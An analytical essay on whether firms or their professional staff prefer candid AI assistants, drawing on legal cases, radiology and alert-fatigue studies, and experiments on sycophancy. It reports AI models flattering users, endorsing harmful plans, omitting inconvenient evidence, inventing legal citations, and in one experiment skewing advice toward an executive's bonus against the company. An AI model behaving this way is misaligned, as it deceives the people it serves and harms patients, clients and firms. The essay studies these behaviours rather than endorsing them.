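# Firms and Individual Professionals as Customers for Candid AI

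## Who buys the AI, who uses it and who pays for its mistakes

Hospitals, law firms and banks buy AI assistants for their staff that can read documents, answer questions and comment on reasoning in ordinary language. Suppose a hospital physician decides that a patient's chest pain is acid reflux and asks the assistant to check that conclusion before the patient goes home. The blood tests show a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and reflux does not explain it. The assistant can point this out, or it can agree that reflux fits the symptoms, compliment the physician's reasoning and leave out the troponin. The physician may find agreement more pleasant to read, but the hospital has reason to prefer the warning because it may have to answer for a missed heart attack.

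It is an open question whether the organisation that buys such a tool and the expert who uses it want different things from it, and the question affects a good deal of professional work. In an American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, though that figure includes paperwork as well as advice.

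Someone chooses the AI tool, someone uses it, and someone bears the consequences when it is wrong. Here, "the firm" means the organisation that chooses and pays for the tool, such as a hospital, law firm or bank. "The professional" is the lawyer, clinician, analyst or other expert who uses the tool and makes or signs the decision. "The vendor" is the company that builds or sells it.

Who pays for an AI's mistakes is less clear than who chooses it or who uses it. The patient suffers the harm, and the law decides how much of the loss moves to someone else. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) names three parties who might be liable when an algorithm's suggestion leads to harm: the physician who signed the note, the hospital that bought the platform, and the vendor whose terms limit its liability. It adds that the legal system has not fully settled which of them is responsible. According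 to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), American malpractice law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even where AI was involved, exposes vendors to little liability, and may give hospitals a share depending on the facts. Many vendor contracts also shift liability towards physicians. An interview in Medical Economics (2026) describes contracts that require a physician's sign-off and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability.

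Some healthcare organisations accept some responsibility for harm from the tools they introduce. An article in HIT Consultant (2025) argues that such harm is the organisation's own malpractice, even if the vendor has signed an indemnity. Patients have sued on several legal theories. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes one suit alleging that a hospital failed to update a surgical microscope's software, and a group of suits against the developer, the physician or both after a physician consulted software about care. Elsewhere, Stanford HAI advises hospitals to bargain for licence terms that make developers carry part of the liability.

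In American medicine, legal blame often falls first on the professional, which qualifies the common picture of the firm paying for most errors. An employer or insurer may still pay the damages, but the harm to the physician's reputation remains personal.

### Four ways of dividing the roles

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tool | Who uses it | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's licence | The firm | The professional | Both, in shares that law and contract set |
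| An employee's own account | The professional, sometimes against the firm's policy | The professional | Both, although the firm never chose the tool |
| A free tool for verified professionals | The professional | The professional | The professional first; an employer may share it |
| Self-employment | The professional | The professional | The professional |

The roles are most clearly separated when a firm buys the licence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the help page for its hospital product, describes a contract under which the organisation buys a shared pool of credits and its administrators decide which staff may use the clinical search function. The page also states that final decisions always remain with the clinician. A physician in such a hospital may have had no say in choosing the tool but is still responsible for decisions made with it.

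Employees also bring their own AI tools to work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points in a pair of motions. He pasted them in without looking them up. Five citations were false, some because the cases did not exist and others because the cases had nothing to do with the point. Reeves told the court that he had known of the firm's limits on AI and had not complied with them. The judge publicly reprimanded Reeves and two other lawyers who had not run the searches, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of the other two, who filed the motions, testified that he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added.

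The court released the firm without sanction. Under the federal rule that Butler Snow cited in its own filing, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reported that the judge found the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, and Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that the judge pointed to its repeated internal warnings about AI. Butler Snow still had to apologise and hire another large firm to review its citations. This is one case, and it concerns invented authorities rather than flattery, but it shows that a written policy can shift the formal penalty from the firm to its lawyers, including lawyers who never used the tool.

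Some vendors offer professionals a free product directly. According to *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, another OpenAI help page, American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists can sign up individually once they prove they hold a licence. They can do so even if their employer already pays for the hospital version, so a clinician can have two assistants from the same vendor, only one of which the hospital chose. The clinician remains responsible for all care decisions.

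A self-employed professional buys the AI, uses it and pays for its mistakes, apart from any loss that falls on the client. Solo lawyers are numerous enough that Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, counted them as a separate group when it sorted court filings tainted by AI errors by size of firm. If solo lawyers like an agreeable assistant as much as employed lawyers do, the cause cannot be that someone else pays for the errors.

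### The basic terms

A candid AI says what its evidence supports, including that the user is wrong or that it does not know. For example, if a user asks it to confirm that a lease allows termination on thirty days' notice, but the clause requires ninety, it tells the user about the ninety-day requirement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, describes a similar standard. Claude should express no more confidence than it has, disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". The document states what Anthropic intends, so how a given model behaves still has to be tested.

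Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An assistant is sycophantic if it values a company more highly because an analyst mentioned thinking its shares were cheap. In the best-known episode, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

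A contradiction is an AI output that conflicts with a judgment the professional has already made, as when the hospital's assistant points to the troponin. If the professional was right, the contradiction is a false alarm. For example, the assistant might warn a pharmacist about a drug interaction that the pharmacist has already correctly ruled out.

An override is a professional's decision to follow their own judgment instead of the AI's. For example, a radiologist might report a brain scan as clear after the software has marked a possible bleed. Wrong overrides may be expensive. According to AJMC, departing from an AI that had correctly detected a haemorrhage can make a radiologist more liable in the eyes of jurors.

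Automation bias is accepting an automated output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Reeves's unchecked citations are an example. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI advice that would have improved the decision, as when a loan officer dismisses a correct warning that a borrower has counted the same revenue twice. A vendor or firm can try to limit both through abstention, in which the AI withholds advice in some cases. For example, a tool might comment on a contract only where its evidence is strong.

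### Agreement in substance and agreement in tone

An assistant can please its user through what it concludes or how it words the conclusion. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* explains that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy call the first numerical sycophancy and the second verbal sycophancy. If an analyst expects a company's revenue to grow by 12% when the evidence supports 6%, an assistant that answers 9% has shifted its estimate towards the analyst's belief, however dry its wording, while one that answers 6% with compliments is only verbally sycophantic.

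Sycophantic agreement in substance is hard to detect, because an AI that agrees with a user may be right, and one that agrees with a false claim might have made the same mistake unprompted. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a model's agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model first answered a neutral question correctly. For example, a model is sycophantic if it answers 6 when asked for 18 minus 12, but 5 once a user has proposed 5. The physician in the hospital sees only one answer and cannot make this comparison. The assistant's agreement is useful to the physician only if the assistant would have disagreed had the evidence pointed elsewhere.

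The same study examined the internal activity of several open models during sycophantic agreement, correct agreement and praise. In the later layers, each behaviour had a separate pattern of activity, and adding or subtracting one pattern could raise or lower that behaviour while leaving the others nearly unchanged. Training a model to flatter less therefore may not necessarily make it more willing to correct people. The models were fairly small and the main tests used simple arithmetic and facts, so the study shows that sycophantic and correct agreement can vary separately, but a hospital can't infer from it how far they do so in the product it has bought.

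Flattery also varies with the kind of question. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues counted praise as excessive when it went beyond what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's likely ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry, 1.3% on economics and 41.9% on moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses on moral reasoning. Professional work includes questions with checkable answers, such as the right drug dose, and more open-ended ones, such as whether a client should settle. However, the study did not test legal or clinical advice, and people disagree about what counts as excessive praise. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels.

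Some writers would not count praise alone as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the response shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer less grounded in evidence, for instance by dropping a needed correction. By this rule, the assistant that omits the troponin is sycophantic, while one that thanks the physician warmly and then raises the troponin is only polite. The rule is stricter than everyday usage, and the paper tests it on just 48 items, but its third condition covers what matters most to whoever bears the consequences of errors.

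Substance and tone also seem to affect people differently. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views through a one-sided selection of facts, while validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. A professional could in principle have an enjoyable assistant that doesn't leave them overconfident, if the vendor adjusts validation and the selection of facts separately.

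### One party acting for another

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and information. A hospital, for example, relies on its physicians. It cannot sit in on every consultation, and a physician may care about finishing the shift or not looking foolish as well as about the patient and the hospital. The AI is another agent, and it serves both the hospital and the physician.

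Vendors have had to decide whom their models serve when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's document distinguishes operators, who build products on Claude, from users, who talk to it, and generally gives operators more trust. These categories don't correspond exactly to firms and professionals. A bank that builds its own assistant on Claude is an operator, but a law firm that buys a finished product from another company may be neither operator nor user, even though it signed the contract and its lawyers use the product.

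*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that an AI can side with a person against the organisation without being asked. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research, marketing or equipment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either just above or just below that target. The researchers changed two sentences of the models' standing instructions so that the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version included an instruction to be objective.

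When the bonus was in danger, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts to research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, while those reporting to the auditor raised theirs by 4.3. The gap of 3.8 points is small and statistically borderline, though the evidence for it is slightly stronger when the board and auditor versions are pooled. The danger to the bonus made no detectable difference to recommendations on equipment purchases, which could not affect the bonus. The gap was wider in a follow-up, where the models responded by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the executive they reported to and by 4.2 when it belonged to a colleague. Three of the eight models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) showed no significant bias towards the chief executive. All eight are older or lighter than the best models now on sale, and the researchers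 picked them partly for variety, so the average is weak evidence about AI in general. But the study created the same conflict as the hospital scene, between the person an assistant answers to and the organisation that person works for.

### The claim to test

The claim is that firms want candour from AI more than their professionals do, because a correction saves the firm part of the cost of an error, while the professional bears the interruption, the extra work and the discomfort of having been wrong. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) calls sycophancy a "strategic liability" for managers, who need advice that questions their proposals. This argument concerns what organisations should want and does not measure what they buy.

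The claim could fail because professionals want candour too, and they have strong reasons to. Reeves lost his place in the case, while his firm kept its place. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. Someone whose licence depends on the answer may well prefer an unwelcome correction at their desk to a public one in court. Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?* recounts a backlash in August 2025 from users who complained that GPT-5 was less agreeable than its predecessor, but these users were ChatGPT's general public, and their complaint may have been about warmth more than correctness.

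It could also fail because firms may not want candour, or may want other things more. When the AI contradicts a user, the disagreement takes time to resolve, and a firm that bought the tool to get through more work may count that time as a defect. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reviews lawyers' explanations to the courts, which include pressure from their firms and the industry to be more productive and take on more cases. Lawyers facing sanctions have a motive to blame their employers, and more of them blamed their assistants. Still, a firm that rewards its staff for speed probably wants speed from its software too.

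## When a correction pays for the firm but not for the professional

A correction has a cost as well as a benefit. If the hospital's assistant points out the troponin and the physician keeps the patient in, the hospital may avoid a lawsuit and the physician may avoid a share of the blame. The physician has also spent several minutes going back through the chart and has had to admit a mistake. Whether the hospital and the physician want the same assistant depends on how these amounts compare. The professional gains from a candid AI if

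s × L × E > c × N

L is the average cost of an error to everyone who pays for it, and s is the professional's share of that cost. E is the number of errors the AI prevents, minus the new ones it causes. N is the number of times it contradicts the professional, and c is the professional's loss from each contradiction in time, effort, embarrassment and legal exposure. An AI that always agrees prevents no errors and never contradicts the professional, so the formula compares a candid assistant with a fully agreeable one. The firm saves the rest of the error costs, (1 − s) × L × E.

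### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and show only how a correction can pay for the firm but not for the professional. A professional decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. The AI contradicts 60 of the wrong decisions and 72 of the right ones, 132 in all. The professional follows the AI on 30 of the wrong decisions and none of the right ones. Each error costs $20,000, of which the professional bears 5%, and each contradiction costs the professional $250.

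Preventing 30 errors saves $600,000. The firm bears 95% of the cost of errors, so it saves $570,000, and the professional saves the other $30,000. But the professional spends $250 dealing with each of the 132 contradictions, or $33,000 in total, and ends up $3,000 worse off. To break even, the professional would have to bear 5.5% of the cost of errors.

| Invented case | Errors avoided | Contradictions | Firm's gain | Professional's gain | Break-even share |
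|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 false alarms, all overridden | 30 | 132 | $570,000 | −$3,000 | 5.5% |
| 18 false alarms, all overridden | 30 | 78 | $570,000 | $10,500 | 3.25% |
| 72 false alarms, a tenth followed | 22.8 | 132 | $433,200 | −$10,200 | 7.2% |

Cutting the false alarms from 72 to 18 turns the professional's loss into a gain but doesn't change the firm's gain, because the firm loses money on a false alarm only when the professional follows it. If the professional follows a tenth of the 72, the AI causes 7.2 new errors, and both the firm and the professional do worse.

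Whether the professional breaks even also depends on how often they follow the AI. They would break even by following it on 33 of the 60 errors instead of 30. A professional who overrides every contradiction pays for all of them and saves nothing, so they have good reason to prefer an agreeable assistant. The firm gains nothing from the candid one in that case either.

The example leaves out the fact that a firm paying salaries also pays for part of the time its staff spend on contradictions, which narrows the gap. A 5% share may also be too low for someone whose licence is at risk, like the Butler Snow partner who was removed from the case while his firm stayed on. At 10%, the professional gains $27,000 and wants the same assistant as the firm. Even at 5%, candour is worth $567,000 to the two of them together, so the conflict is over a small sum. But the professional uses the tool every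 day and notices the cost, while most of the savings go to someone else.

### Time and mental effort

Some of the best evidence on the burden of being contradicted comes from a single hospital. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, observing more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months from January 2019. The radiologists formed a judgment before looking at the output of an AI tool, which gave no reasons. In all three departments, the tool's output differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases observed.

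The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, investigated the disagreements. They zoomed in on each spot the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist, given three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another put a case aside when the AI failed to load, pressed a technician for the result and reluctantly finished the report without it. These radiologists were busy as well, but they thought the extra time was worthwhile because the tool sometimes found nodules they had missed.

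The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look. They read more than 100 patients' scans a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One of them described the tool as "just another step for me to do". If a disagreement with an AI takes three minutes to settle, it costs only $30 even at $600 an hour, far below the $250 in the worked example. But if the AI disagrees on 60 of 100 cases, settling them all adds three hours to the working day, and the radiologist has to work longer or give the next patient less attention.

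The radiologists in the third department, who judged children's bone age from hand X-rays, did not investigate the disagreements either. They considered the task fairly simple and had a single image to examine.

All three groups worked for the same hospital, and both cancer departments dealt with errors that could be fatal, so a difference in who bears the consequences of errors probably does not explain why one group welcomed contradictions and another ignored them. The groups differed more obviously in how much time a contradiction took from their other work and how often the radiologists expected it to be right. They could not easily check that expectation. Lebovitz and colleagues note that, without full information on patients' later outcomes, nobody could tell whether ignoring the AI had improved or worsened care. The tools only marked a location or gave a number. An assistant that explains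 itself in words might make a disagreement quicker to resolve, although the explanation also takes time to read.

The number of warnings matters as well as the time each one takes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied alert fatigue, which is clinicians' declining response to automated warnings, using the 2010 to 2013 records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software had produced about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccines or diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

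Clinicians' rate of accepting reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. If clinicians had been getting used to the reminders, their acceptance of six newly introduced ones would have fallen over the following months, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the lower acceptance was more likely due to the effort of sorting useful messages from useless ones.

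The study compares clinicians with one another, so something else about those who received many reminders might explain part of the difference. Most reminders also pointed out something the clinician had not yet done, which is milder than disputing a diagnosis. Still, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance, even though the AI's advice was always sound.

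If useless warnings make people less willing to accept useful ones, the worked example understates what false alarms cost the firm. In the example, the professional accepts the AI's corrections of 30 errors whether there are 72 false alarms or 18. Suppose instead that a professional who sees only 18 false alarms accepts corrections of 40 errors. The firm's gain then rises from $570,000 to $760,000, and the professional's from $10,500 to $20,500. Here the firm and the professional both want a candid AI that is seldom wrong.

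A warning can also save effort. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained of alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, and they tended to dismiss these quickly. But they also described alerts that saved time or supplied information they might have forgotten. For useful alerts like those, c may be close to zero or even negative.

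### Standing

A professional who is corrected may lose the respect of whoever is watching. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two mistakes or none. The technician checked the work against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked under an AI that monitored the scan automatically. Every mistake was corrected and every scan succeeded. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advising, which had 157 participants.

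Visible mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert, even though the outcome was successful. General trust fell from 79 to 68 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to use the same expert again fell from 5.6 to 4.6 out of 7. Trust in the AI did not detectably change. The researchers found no evidence that the loss differed between medicine and academic advising.

Using the AI did not make technicians seem less expert. Those who asked it for help seemed about as expert as those who used the book (average ratings of 5.0 and 4.6 out of 7), and those under automatic monitoring seemed more expert than either (5.7). A technician who made two mistakes under automatic monitoring was rated slightly more expert than one who made none and used the book, but these groups had fewer than 30 people each and the researchers did not test that comparison.

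For professionals who worry about their standing, it may matter who sees the correction. If a note about troponin appears only on the physician's screen, before the patient has heard any diagnosis, nobody else sees the mistake, but reading the note aloud at the bedside would expose it. The experiment is a limited guide to professional life. Its participants were members of the public, while a junior lawyer may care more about what a partner thinks. The AI was also always right and the technician always accepted its corrections, so the experiment did not test what happens when a professional overrides an AI in front of others.

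### The written record

The article *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. A radiologist who overrides the AI at one of these institutions leaves a record of the disagreement that patients, colleagues and lawyers can find. The article also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

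Patients who see the disagreement do not always hold it against the radiologist. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving lung cancer screening results. Some read only a radiologist's report. Others also read an AI's assessment, which either agreed with the radiologist or recommended less or more testing than the radiologist did.

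When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.0 on a six-point scale, against about 4.6 in each of the other groups. Only 48% chose to follow the radiologist's advice, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups. They also rated the radiologist lower and were less likely to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. These differences did not appear when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

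This asymmetry matters for the hospital's assistant because a warning about troponin is a reason to order more tests. A physician who overrides the warning looks careless if the patient sees the record, whereas few patients would mind if the physician ordered a test the assistant had called unnecessary. In this experiment, the AI's agreement protected the radiologist from criticism but did not improve patients' opinion of the radiologist compared with having no AI.

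The legal consequences of an override could be more serious. In experiments with mock jurors, Michael Bernstein and colleagues measured how much more harshly people judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that was right. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

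We can apply that increase to the worked example if we assume that the professional's expected loss rises in proportion to the chance of losing a case. An error in the example costs the professional $1,000 (5% of $20,000), and a warning on file would raise that to about $1,340. The professional overrode the AI on 30 real errors, so the record adds about $10,000, or $77 for each of the 132 contradictions. This estimate applies jurors' verdicts to invented sums, but it suggests that the record alone could make up a sizeable part of c. The record also gives a professional who would miss the bleed anyway a reason to prefer an AI that misses it too.

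When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly reports a scan as clear reduced the proportion who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

How the radiologist uses the AI also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes another experiment by the group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist saw none. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already present. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes longer but lowers the legal risk. The professional can therefore reduce the legal risk in c by spending more time,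 but a breast radiologist with 100 scans to read may not have that time.

All these jurors judged a case in which the AI was right and the patient was harmed. Radiologists get no credit for the many false alarms they correctly override, because those cases never reach a court. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments are better evidence of what professionals have reason to fear than of what courts will decide.

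*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond American jurors by repeating an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so the physicians stood in for those experts. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the patient's physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation.

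All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject a recommendation for the standard dose than to accept it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they judged acceptance and rejection about equally reasonable. But a physician who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, so participants might object to the treatment rather than the override. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose avoids this problem. Among the Americans, physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 out of 7 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when it had recommended the unusual dose. Physicians who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had not. For both doses, physicians who went against the AI scored 0.42 points lower.

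The results in Germany were less uniform. Physicians there judged going against the AI significantly more harshly only when the patient had received the unusual dose, and the public did so only when the patient had received the standard dose. The penalty is fairly small and varies with the case, but it does not seem to be limited to American jurors.

### When overriding costs too much

Professionals may follow an AI against their better judgment if overriding it is risky enough for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this problem economically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The decision-maker in their model cares about all the harm that a wrong decision causes, but suffers an extra personal loss from a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. That loss could come from an audit or a lawsuit. It could also be psychological, because people tend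 to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure losses against the algorithm's recommendation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a physician is deciding whether to order a test. A needless test does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 9, so the physician should order the test when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that missing a disease after the algorithm has recommended the test harms the physician by a further 10 units. The physician will then order it whenever the chance is above 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. If a patient's chance of disease is 7% after the physician has weighed everything, including the algorithm's advice, the physician orders a test that does more harm than good, and what the physician learned from examining the patient doesn't change that decision.

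Grayson Baird, who worked with Bernstein on the juror experiments, makes the same argument about radiology. He told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and patients then face the anxiety and expense of unnecessary follow-up. The firm can also lose money. In the worked example, following a tenth of the false alarms costs it $136,800.

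McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the physician receives advice and do not ask whether the physician would choose to. But their model suggests why a professional might prefer an agreeable assistant. The extra loss can arise only when there is a recommendation to reject, and an AI that agrees never makes such a recommendation.

### The self-employed professional

If the division of costs were the whole explanation, the conflict between firm and professional should disappear when one person is both. For a self-employed professional, s is close to 1. In the worked example, that person saves $600,000, spends $33,000 on contradictions and gains $567,000. An agreeable AI would be the better choice only if each contradiction cost more than $4,545. Preventing two errors in 1,000 cases would be enough to justify the candid one.

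In practice, s, the share of an error's cost that the professional bears, may be well below 1. A solo lawyer's client bears some of the loss from bad advice, and an insurer may pay part of the rest. But the break-even share is only 5.5%, so a solo lawyer who bears a tenth of the cost still gains $27,000. The cost of each error matters more. If an error cost $200 instead of $20,000, preventing 30 of them would save only $6,000, and a self-employed professional could sensibly decide that candour was not worth interruptions costing $33,000.

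A self-employed professional who prefers agreement even when errors are expensive must have some other reason. One possibility is fear of the written record, since the decision-maker in McLaughlin and Spiess's model bears the full cost of errors and still gives the algorithm's advice too much weight. Another is that people notice every interruption but seldom learn which errors they avoided, so they may think E is close to zero when it is 30. Overconfidence would also make them underestimate E. Or they may enjoy being told they are right, and bearing a larger share of the costs would do little to change that.

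The studies of radiologists and primary care clinicians cannot separate these explanations, because they did not compare employees with self-employed people. Researchers could test this directly by offering solo practitioners and employees of large firms the same two assistants, one candid and one agreeable, for the same work, and comparing how often each group chose the agreeable one.

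## Do professionals prefer an AI that agrees with them?

People can like being agreed with without wanting a source that always agrees. A physician who has settled on a diagnosis of acid reflux would probably be glad if the assistant agreed, just as a patient is glad of a clear scan. But the patient would not want a scanner that reports every scan as clear, and the physician may not want an assistant that endorses every diagnosis. Professionals would choose a sycophantic tool on purpose only if they wanted constant agreement, and much of the evidence that people like agreement could reflect only that they like good news.

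### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often AI models take their users' side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, thousands of messages from people describing something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did.

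On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time. A second set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Because these posts were chosen so that the human rate is zero, the overall 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. A third set described harmful, dishonest or illegal plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of the plans on which they took a clear position.

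According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the human answers came from advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit. Strangers on a forum may be blunter than a colleague, so the gap between an AI and a tactful coworker could be smaller.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how people react to an AI that takes their side. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from the forum, then read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Its sycophantic version affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

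In all three experiments, people who received the sycophantic replies rated them higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The earlier version of the paper covered two of the experiments and put the increase in rated quality at about 9% in each. Sycophancy also affected how people judged their own conduct. After the live chats, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who had used the other one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to either judgment, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person.

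These participants may have rated the sycophantic AI highly because they mistook its replies for impartial, good advice, rather than because they wanted flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and often expressed support in neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

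*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes another experiment, by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. Because Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, the result does not establish that the challenging chatbot taught them more or improved their decisions. The ordinary model's effects were similar to the validating chatbot's.

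### Decisions about money and facts

People seem less keen on extra agreement when they are making a practical decision. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten of 30 decision tasks. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, investing in a fund and deciding how much money to give a stranger. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30.

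Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided straight away, and in others they first spent about three minutes discussing the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. About half of these conversations used a standard friendly chatbot. In the rest, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The instruction increased that to 77%.

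After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. Average ratings were about 3.5, and the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

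These differences are tiny, and the last is only borderline statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from about three points less demand to almost exactly zero, which makes an undetected preference for more sycophancy unlikely. Participants cared more about which model they got. They rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

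The standard chatbot also helped people decide, despite its bias towards their leanings. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who had no conversation. Across all the tasks, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together in their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict this result, and 82% expected such an AI to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices ended up about as far apart as with no conversation.

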